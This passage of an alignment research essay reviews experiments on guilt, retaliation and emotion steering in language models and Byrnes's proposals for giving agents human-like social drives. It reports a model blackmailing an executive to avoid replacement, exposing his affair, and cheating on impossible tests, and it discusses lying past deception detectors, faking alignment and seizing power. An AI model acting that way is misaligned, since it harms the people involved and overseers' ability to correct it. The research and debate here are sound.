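| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

The original prompt called the pool a "climate account" and said the group "must" reach the target. Removing this wording made little difference, but telling the models that only their own cash mattered stopped most of the pointless giving. This helps reconcile the results with *CoopEval*, because how a model treats others depends heavily on whether the prompt tells it to be selfish.

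Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed 2 units in nearly every round, including the last. It did the same at zero risk, when nobody could benefit, so its apparent pass on the last-round test may only reflect a tendency to split things equally.

Qwen3-235B did almost the opposite, usually giving 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. Suppose the pool stands at 108 before the last round, and a player with 22 units left expects the other five to give 2 each. If the player also gives 2, it keeps 20 for certain. If it gives nothing, it keeps 22 with probability 1 − *p*, which averages 2.2 when *p* is 0.9. When the pool was one round of equal shares short, Qwen3-235B gave nothing 92 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 0.1 per cent. A selfish player would give nothing at that point only if it expected someone else to stop too. Qwen3-235B stopped just as often when the others'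 equal shares were already enough, so it seems to have been responding to the round number.

Most models didn't retaliate fully against free riders. When playing with five scripted partners who never gave anything, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave about 8 units in total, far below its usual 21, but Qwen3-235B gave about 30, more than its usual 18. Claude's drop may not have been retaliation, because one player can't reach the target alone, so giving was pointless.

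Huynh and colleagues also simulated populations in which agents copied models that earned more. When the whole population was one group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to its partners. Under this selection, groups reached the target 47 per cent of the time at a risk of 0.9, compared with 76 per cent when models were picked at random. In a randomly mixed population of 30, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. A player in a small pool can get ahead by doing something that leaves everyone worse off, as the vengeful players did in Huck and Oechssler's small groups.

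### Accidents and retaliation

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models to write whole strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. Programs then played the strategies against each other, and a simulated population of 12 agents evolved until only one attitude remained. When the three attitudes started in equal numbers, the cooperative one was the most common winner in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt.

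Accidents weakened this advantage. With strategies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from the basic prompt, aggressive agents took over in 2 per cent of runs without accidents and in 24 per cent when each move had a 10 per cent chance of flipping. When 8 of the 12 agents were aggressive at the start, accidents raised the figure from 12 to 60 per cent.

Models of apology predict that guilt is useful under these conditions. But the shares cover whole attitudes, so they don't show whether any strategy tried to make amends after an accidental defection. The prompts also assigned the attitudes, so the results show which strategies succeed, but not which attitude a model would take by itself. Zúñiga Bolívar cites a simulation of hundreds of agents in which newer models made outcomes worse, so the cooperative advantage may not extend to larger populations.

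*CoopEval* has more direct evidence of retaliation. When partners changed every round and the models could see each new partner's record, they defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. Defecting also earns a player more in that round, so either punishment or self-interest could explain this. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet, which is hard to explain as rewarding good behaviour and punishing bad. They never gave reciprocity as a reason for their choices in this setup.

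### Steering choices in the ultimatum game

Refusing a low offer in the ultimatum game is a better test of resentment, because the refusal loses the responder money. Some recent studies of language models include this game and also change the model's internal state. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers look for a direction in this space that corresponds to a concept, such as anger, and then push the activations along it:

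*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *h* is the original list of activations, *v* is the direction vector and α is the strength of the push. Pushing activations in this way is called steering, and a negative α pushes the model away from the concept. If steering changes the model's choices, the direction can influence them, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between activations and behaviour.

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) derived a vector from a model's choices in the dictator game and used it to steer the model in other games. In a trust game, the average investment was 16.4 per cent of the investor's money without steering, 43.2 per cent with positive steering and 2.8 per cent with negative steering. In the ultimatum game, positive steering made the model's choices more generous or fair. But generosity and fairness can conflict for a responder.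 A generous responder might accept a small share so that the proposer can keep the rest, while one who cares about equal treatment might refuse it. So the result shows that one internal vector affects several kinds of social choice, but not that the model resents small offers.

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, steered small models towards anger, joy, fear, disgust, sadness and surprise, but not guilt. They tested the models on seven kinds of game, including the ultimatum game, the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, set in business, diplomacy and a computer game so that the models couldn't rely on textbook examples. The emotions changed the models' choices, but often unstably, and sometimes in the opposite direction from that expected from human studies.

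One possible reason is that the steering didn't always produce the intended state. In a separate check, Lin and colleagues steered one layer at a time in Qwen2.5 models and asked each model to choose a label for its current emotion. At a steering strength of 1, anger ranked first in 20 of 88 layers, and fear in none. The main experiment steered a third of the layers at once, which may work better. Even so, a model that didn't act like a frightened person may never have been in a fear-like state.

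### Emotion vectors in Claude

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) is an Anthropic study of the company's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers instructed the model to write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, conveying the emotion without naming it. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations across that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text.

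The resulting vectors respond to the meaning of a situation. When a user reports taking a painkiller, fear-related activations are stronger if the dose is dangerous, even when only the number in the message changes. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) had earlier reported similar emotion representations in other models. These were consistent across languages, and steering towards sadness, anger or fear changed how the models rewrote a text. Sofroniew and colleagues also tested the model's decisions.

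In one test, the model played an AI assistant at a company. It read emails showing that the technology chief was about to replace it and was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22 per cent of trials. Steering its activations towards desperation, at a strength of 5 per cent of their usual size, raised the rate to 72 per cent, while steering equally strongly towards calm reduced it to zero. The test used an early version of the model because the final version too often identified the scenario as a test.

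Anger had a less regular effect. A small push increased blackmail, but the rate fell again as the push grew stronger. At 10 per cent, the model exposed the affair to the whole company. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to revenge, because the model harmed Kyle, who had threatened it, and gave up its leverage over him in doing so. But Sofroniew and colleagues think extreme anger disrupted its planning, and a strong push away from calm often led to the same exposure, so general agitation could explain it. If the cause was something like vengeful anger, an angry model should be much more likely to harm Kyle than a colleague who had done nothing to it.

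The 171 vectors include one for guilt, which makes words such as "conscience" and "shame" more likely. It activated when a user had missed their mother's birthday to go to a party, but the guilt was the user's. The steering results that Sofroniew and colleagues discuss don't include guilt; the closest emotion is nervousness. Steering the model away from nervousness increased blackmail, and the model expressed few moral reservations. People might behave similarly because they don't anticipate guilt or because they no longer fear being caught.

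A model's text doesn't always reveal the state that influences it. In another experiment, Claude was asked to write code for tests that were impossible to pass, and it could either admit defeat or cheat. Pushing the model towards desperation greatly increased cheating, although in one example its writing stayed calm and methodical. A transcript without angry or guilty language therefore doesn't prove that no such state influenced the model, just as an apology doesn't prove remorse.

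### Guilt without a lasting mood

Human guilt usually persists until the person has made amends or forgotten the offence. The emotion vectors in Claude mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, for any character, including the user and people in stories. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a signal that stayed active throughout a speaker's emotional state but found no convincing one.

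A language model may not need such a signal. It can use earlier text whenever it writes, so an offence in the conversation could influence each new response without a mood in between. Deleting the offence from the record halfway through a game could test this. If the model's hostility depended only on access to the offence, it should end immediately, whereas a person who forgets the details of an insult may stay angry.

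### Separating imitation from reward

Comparing a model before and after post-training can help show where its emotion representations came from. Sofroniew and colleagues applied the same emotion vectors to both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across emotions, activations in the two versions correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Post-training increased activation of the "brooding" and "gloomy" vectors and reduced activation of the "playful" and "spiteful" ones. Pretraining therefore seems to have created most of the representations, and post-training changed how strongly different situations activate them.

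This is evidence that post-training can adjust an emotion-like state, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reward. A better experiment would train several copies of one pretrained model on the same games with different rewards. Tennant and colleagues' method of fine-tuning with moral rewards would suit this. If a reward that penalised harm made the guilt vector more active after the model harmed someone, and a selfish reward didn't, the difference would be due to the reward.

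An experimenter could test whether such a state also works like guilt by using the comparison suggested earlier for Cannell's and Byrnes's accounts, between how many points the model gives to a partner it has harmed by accident and how many it gives to one who was merely unlucky. If the model gave more to the partner it had harmed, and steering against guilt removed the extra giving without changing its ordinary generosity, it would have an internal state that functions much like guilt. The prompt would need to leave the model's goal open, since an instruction to maximise points could hide the effect.

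None of this would establish that the model feels guilty. The same guilt vector can represent the guilt of a character in a story, which doesn't show that the character feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that depend on such representations, and say that these don't imply subjective experience. They also argue that such emotions matter even if the model is only playing a character. The assistant is itself a character, and the blackmail results show that changing the character's emotions changes what the assistant does.

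## Putting social drives into a capable agent that deals with humans

If a future agent learned mainly from reward rather than from imitating people, its programmers would have to decide what it finds rewarding. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal for how they might do this.

Byrnes considers a hypothetical scenario in which someone has discovered how the human cortex produces intelligence and has built a "brain-like" agent, which learns a model of the world, plans with it and keeps learning from its reward function. The agent is already capable, could easily become far more capable, and doesn't care about human welfare. Other groups are at most a year or two behind, and campaigns to stop such work have failed. Byrnes expects even his favourite plan to fail, but every alternative he can think of looks worse.

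Of the four social rewards in his scheme, he would copy Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and leave out the two that concern enemies.

### Three ingredients

The agent first needs concepts of human feelings that its reward function can use. This is the grounding problem again, and Byrnes considers three solutions. The first is to give the agent human-like emotions, which would provide labels for the feelings it recognises in others. The second, which he leans towards, is to have the agent watch a great deal of video. It would form concepts of feelings because they help it predict what people will do, and programmers would then find and label those concepts. The third is to write the concepts by hand. He doubts that this makes sense, because most of the work is connecting a concept like disappointment to countless faces, voices and situations, and the agent has to learn those connections.

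Labelling the concepts once may not be enough. If programmers keep updating the agent from labelled examples, it will eventually reach situations where the labels no longer match what they intended. If they stop, the agent's concepts will keep changing, and the label for distress may come to refer to something else. Byrnes finds both options unattractive but would mostly keep updating, as human brains do.

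Second, the agent must use these concepts when it thinks about people. Conventional software can already detect faces and speech, so programmers could use it to flag when a person is present. They could also add a small reward for paying attention to people.

The last ingredient is the reward that these thoughts trigger. Videos of happy and suffering strangers could be enough for Sympathy Reward. Approval Reward requires people who react to the agent itself, so live humans would give the agent problems and say "great!" when it solved them. Designers could also choose whose approval counts.

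### Reading an agent's thoughts

Byrnes wants the reward function to read the agent's thoughts because a reward based only on behaviour can't distinguish an honest agent from a dishonest one that never gets caught. If programmers punish the lies they detect, the agent may learn to tell lies that are harder to detect.

Many safety researchers consider this kind of training dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk, argued in 2022 that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches it to have bad thoughts that the detector misses. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) describes a related fear that such training will be fragile and will ruin the tools auditors use to look for scheming.

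Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, accepts that Yudkowsky's argument applies to language models but thinks a brain-like agent could avoid the problem. Such an agent would store its beliefs separately from its desires, with prediction errors changing the beliefs and reward changing only the desires. Reward could make it dislike a plan, but wouldn't directly push it to represent the plan in a form the detector couldn't read.

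A week later Byrnes added a correction. Suppose a lie earns the agent 3 points and the detector deducts 5 whenever it recognises a deceptive plan. The agent then scores −2 for a lie the detector recognises and 3 for one it misses. Reward doesn't create the undetected lies, but if the agent happens to tell one, it will learn to tell more. Byrnes still considers this design much less obviously doomed than the same training in a language model.

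One commenter on that post doubted that the brain has any such system for something as complicated as caring about other people's mental states. Another suggested that the human system is robust because an accurate model of others' feelings is useful for many purposes. Byrnes replied that the model could stay accurate while losing its connection to desire. People with psychopathy who can work out what a victim feels but don't act on it may be an example.

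### Whom the drives are directed at

Byrnes objects to letting social drives evolve among simulated agents, which designers might prefer as a way to skip the neuroscience, because a search is useless if every reward function it can choose from leads to a dangerous agent. Even if some of the reward functions were good, the selected drives might apply only to other simulated agents and not to humans.

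In his exchange with Cannell, Byrnes pointed out that evolved drives would rely on rough cues that another agent is nearby. Agents that later met humans might treat them as members of their own group, as outsiders, or as objects to which social drives don't apply. He thought nobody could predict which.

Cannell found it hard to believe that an agent's social drives would apply to simulated humans but miss real ones. The agent would need a strangely specific way to tell the two apart, and would have to be confident that it was no longer in a simulation. He expected developers to use simulations with realistic humans, built on video-game technology. People readily see minds in animals and even in objects, so he thought an agent raised among lifelike humans would surely recognise real ones.

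Cannell's argument about recognition is persuasive, but an agent can recognise humans without caring about them. As Byrnes noted, people who run factory farms can deal with animals without engaging their social instincts. In an even simpler case, the reward networks that Wang and colleagues evolved had five inputs, one for each player's rewards, so a human who joined the game would not have changed the agents' reward, however well the agents recognised the human.

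The simulated humans would also need to affect the agents' fitness. In the evolutionary models, concern for others spreads when they can repay it or punish its absence, or when they share the same disposition. If simulated humans were useful trading partners, selection might favour concern for whoever is useful to trade with, and real humans might not remain useful to a much more capable agent. A designer could avoid this by scoring agents directly on how they treat simulated humans, but concern for humans would then come from the designer's choice of fitness measure rather than from the agents' dealings with each other.

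In Byrnes's proposal, the designers choose the cues, and they can make the set too narrow or too broad. An agent with too narrow a set would care as little about people as most people care about bacteria, while one with too broad a set might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. The same innate cues can also lead to different results in different cultures. Byrnes speculates that until some time between about 1300 and 800 BC, adults in the Near East reacted to realistic images as if they were alive, which would explain why they fed and dressed statues.

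He leans towards tuning the agent to care about people but not animals, because people generally want animals treated well when this requires no sacrifice from them. That would give animals little protection whenever people had to give something up to treat them well.

A commenter on the proposal raised the possibility that an agent's concern for people might fade with geographic or ideological distance. Such an agent could pass every test that involved only the people who built it. If concern falls with the square of distance, and a person at distance 1 has full weight, then a person at distance 10 has a weight of 1 per cent. The agent would harm one person at distance 1 only to spare more than 100 people at distance 10 from equal harm. If concern falls with the fourth power, it would take more than 10,000.

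### Sympathy and forced bliss

An agent that cares about humans could still treat them terribly. Sympathy Reward depends on how people feel, regardless of what they agreed to, so a powerful agent might get the most reward by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. Byrnes expects roughly this from an agent with only Sympathy Reward. He thinks Approval Reward counteracts it in humans by making them proud of respecting others' wishes and following social norms.

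*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* proposes that people often find it pleasant to do what they expect will satisfy someone else's preferences, even a stranger's. An agent given this drive would leave people alone if they wanted to be left alone. But it might also find it easier to change what people want than to provide it.

Byrnes discusses several questions through a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist fears that sympathy will eventually prevail, because an agent that respects social norms could still shift them gradually until people accepted the drugs. The optimist replies that an agent with foresight would notice where its actions were leading and disapprove. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, but a single very powerful agent could plan ahead.

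The optimist also argues that the strength of sympathy can be adjusted, and that some setting should work between having no effect and overriding everything else. A simple calculation suggests that this setting may depend on how powerful the agent is.

Suppose the agent gets *w* points for each unit of pleasure it causes. A favour gives someone 30 units but deducts 1 point for the agent's effort, so the agent does the favour if *w* is above about 0.033. Drugging an unwilling person produces 100 units, but the disapproval the agent imagines deducts 10 points, so it refrains if *w* is below 0.1. With any value between 0.033 and 0.1, the agent does the favour and doesn't drug anyone. If the agent later becomes able to drug a thousand people at once, doing so produces 100,000 units. If the imagined disapproval still deducts only 10 points, the agent refrains only when *w* is below 0.0001, which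 is too low for it to do the favour. No value of *w* then makes the agent both do the favour and refrain from drugging people, unless the imagined disapproval grows with the number of victims.

### Approval and flattery

Under Approval Reward, an agent that wants people to be pleased with its answers will tell them what they want to hear, and one that wants their lasting approval might try to brainwash them. Byrnes suspects that an agent would learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because people react immediately to how the agent comes across.

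Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, looks for a solution in human pride. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval and could probably get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. The real Hugh would be pleased if the trick worked. But Alex imagines Hugh's reaction while considering the plan, and the imagined Hugh, who knows about the trick, is appalled. This makes the plan unpleasant to Alex, so he is less likely to carry it out.

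In that case Alex's discomfort comes from breaking a standard he has adopted as his own, which is the kind of guilt that Gaudou and colleagues model. This guilt would be safer in a powerful agent than guilt about disappointing someone, because the agent could avoid the latter by making sure its victim never found out.

A commenter on that post objected that nothing would correct the imagined approver if its opinions drifted away from what is good. Real people can tell an agent that it has misjudged them, but an imagined Hugh reflects only what the agent believes about him. Another commenter worried that an agent might seek the approval of other AIs and adopt their values instead of humans'. Byrnes replied to the first objection that the post wasn't a plan and was meant only to show that a brain can act on pride even when it expects people to disapprove.

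Byrnes later proposed how an agent might acquire the right kind of pride. A man might become a proud wine connoisseur because people he admires love wine. Or he might love wine first, come to admire others who talk about it with enthusiasm, and then feel proud of being someone they would like. Byrnes thinks the second route is more promising for AI. He would build an agent that hates being confused and hope that it came to admire clear, honest thinkers and take pride in being one. The agent would study the dangers of advanced AI and share its conclusions, even unwelcome ones, with people.

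Byrnes says he is this kind of person and admits that the idea may appeal to him because it is familiar. He also concedes that nobody who understood AI but had never met a human would design an honest machine in such a roundabout way. His pessimist is terrified of relying on such a design while technology and the balance of power are changing quickly. His optimist hopes a simpler principle explains why it works in people.

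### When nobody can catch the agent

Nobody can retaliate against an agent far stronger than everyone else, so in a sense it is always playing the last round of a repeated game. Byrnes's pessimist gives the example of Byrnes himself, who pictures being caught and feeling ashamed when he is tempted to lie. If a lie gains 3 points and being caught loses 100, this fear deters him as long as the chance of being caught is above 3 per cent. For a superintelligent agent the chance might be one in a million, which would make the expected loss a ten-thousandth of a point, far less than the 3 points gained.

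The optimist answers that pride doesn't depend on that chance. Some people try to live up to what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, and nobody can deceive or brainwash a cartoon character. Byrnes also says he worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, but annoying people hardly bothers him when he is confident he is right. He concludes that he cares mainly about being honest and correct, and less about what others think of him.

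This is one man's introspection, and he has never had the power to lie without risk. The pessimist replies that pride needs occasional reinforcement from real approval and real shame, and that people with unchecked power often start behaving badly or irrationally. The optimist mentions former Singaporean prime minister Lee Kuan Yew, who in Byrnes's view stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years of considerable power. But Byrnes acknowledges that Lee's power was far from absolute, and Lee had also grown up among equals.

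Artificial agents might not need reinforcement to keep their pride, because a designer could preserve it in a second network, as Rong and Kleiman-Weiner preserved a caregiver's rewards. But if a learned reward is fixed, its labels can go out of date as the agent's concepts change. Byrnes comes to believe that some virtuous motives can survive extreme differences in power, but only in an agent with the right kind of pride.

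### Leaving out spite

Byrnes would make the friend-or-enemy parameter always positive to remove pleasure at enemies' suffering and the urge to pick fights. He thinks such an agent would still stand up to bullies, because sympathy for the victims and ordinary planning would give it enough reason to.

Byrnes's main concern about leaving out spite is that the agent might understand people less well. In his account, the circuits that simulate other people's anger learn from one's own, so an agent that had never been angry would have nothing to learn from. It could still work out that a user was furious, as a mechanic diagnoses an engine, but its social rewards might not respond. Byrnes suggests keeping spite at a very low level, or including it only during training, if programmers can't find another way to provide the missing signal.

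A commenter on the proposal suspected that friendship and enmity come from the same processes, and that a more capable system would increasingly resist attempts to separate them. Byrnes thinks different groups of cells in the brain probably control the friendly and hostile rewards. If so, a designer could omit the hostile ones, but the agent might still learn hostility. Suppose one man bullies ten people the agent cares about. Whenever he falls ill, all ten are happier, so his illness predicts reward for the agent. The agent could then learn to welcome bad news about him, even if it also gets some displeasure from his suffering.

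Guilt doesn't seem to need revenge. The guilt-averse agents that Nguyen and colleagues built had no term for retaliation, and in Byrnes's scheme guilt comes from the rewards that concern friends. A parameter that is always positive could make guilt harder to escape, because the agent couldn't relieve it by deciding that its victim was an enemy, though it could still decide that the victim was unimportant. The evidence from people is less helpful, because patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage seem to lose guilt and keep their anger, whereas a designer would want the reverse.

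An agent whose sense of fairness is only a dislike of having more than others will share without any desire for revenge, but it has no reason to refuse an insulting offer. This may be what people want from a machine that works for them. But if it negotiates on someone's behalf, it would need another way to make a refusal credible, such as a binding rule that the other side could inspect. Such a rule could deter unfair offers as effectively as a visible temper, and it wouldn't lead the agent to hurt anyone after the negotiation.

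### Whether safe motives need to be human

Some writers believe that machines need something like guilt. *endogenous alignment* (2026), a post on the Alignment Forum, compares training an AI to raising a child. Parents and teachers use rewards and punishments, but society expects adults to control themselves, mostly through fear, shame and guilt. The post argues that current AI systems have no comparable motive to stay within the rules, and that very powerful ones would be too dangerous without one. It endorses Byrnes's research and mentions Softmax, an organisation that is trying to give AIs social instincts. It acknowledges that people sometimes respond to fear, shame and guilt by hiding what they did.

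*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that an AI can be safe without having motives like ours. The essay criticises Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that machine learning will produce powerful AIs with alien motives and that this will lead to disaster. Carlsmith replies that an AI with alien motives is safe if it behaves safely whenever it actually encounters a situation where it could do serious harm. An AI that always refused to seize power would meet this standard even if its reasons made no sense to us and it had never felt anything like guilt.

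This target is easier than Byrnes's because it doesn't require reproducing human social drives. But developers would have to get the behaviour right in situations they can't safely test. Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI with long-term goals might look for a harmful plan that its scruples happen not to forbid, and that it might fake good behaviour during training. Human-like drives don't remove either risk, as the pessimist's worry about slowly shifting norms shows.

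Obedience without concern could also go wrong. In Conitzer's (2026) story *ant aligned humans*, humans serve colonies of ants and take deep satisfaction in killing an anteater for them. When the ants begin to die in large numbers for no obvious reason, the humans don't know whether they should respond. They carry on with their tasks and aren't especially troubled.

In the comments on Byrnes's proposal, a reader defended another rival approach, from William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley's report *Risk-Averse AIs*. The report proposes AIs that value a small, certain payment almost as much as a vast prize. Such an AI would accept modest pay rather than gamble on taking over the world, whatever its other goals. Its good behaviour would depend on the deal it was offered and would not require guilt or sympathy.

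Byrnes replied with an example in which the AI's owners ask it how to stop a rival company from releasing a system that would destroy everyone, including the AI. Rebellion would work half the time. Honest advice would work only if the owners believed it, so the AI does better by rebelling unless they would believe it more than half the time. It might also prefer to give pleasing but useless advice and collect its payment before the disaster. The reader agreed that this was a flaw but thought people would let a trustworthy AI act without checking its plans. Byrnes answered that an unchecked AI could take whatever it wanted without risk, so the payment would no longer restrain it. His own truth-seeking agent would face the same skeptical owners, and if they stopped checking its advice, they would be relying entirely on its pride in being honest.
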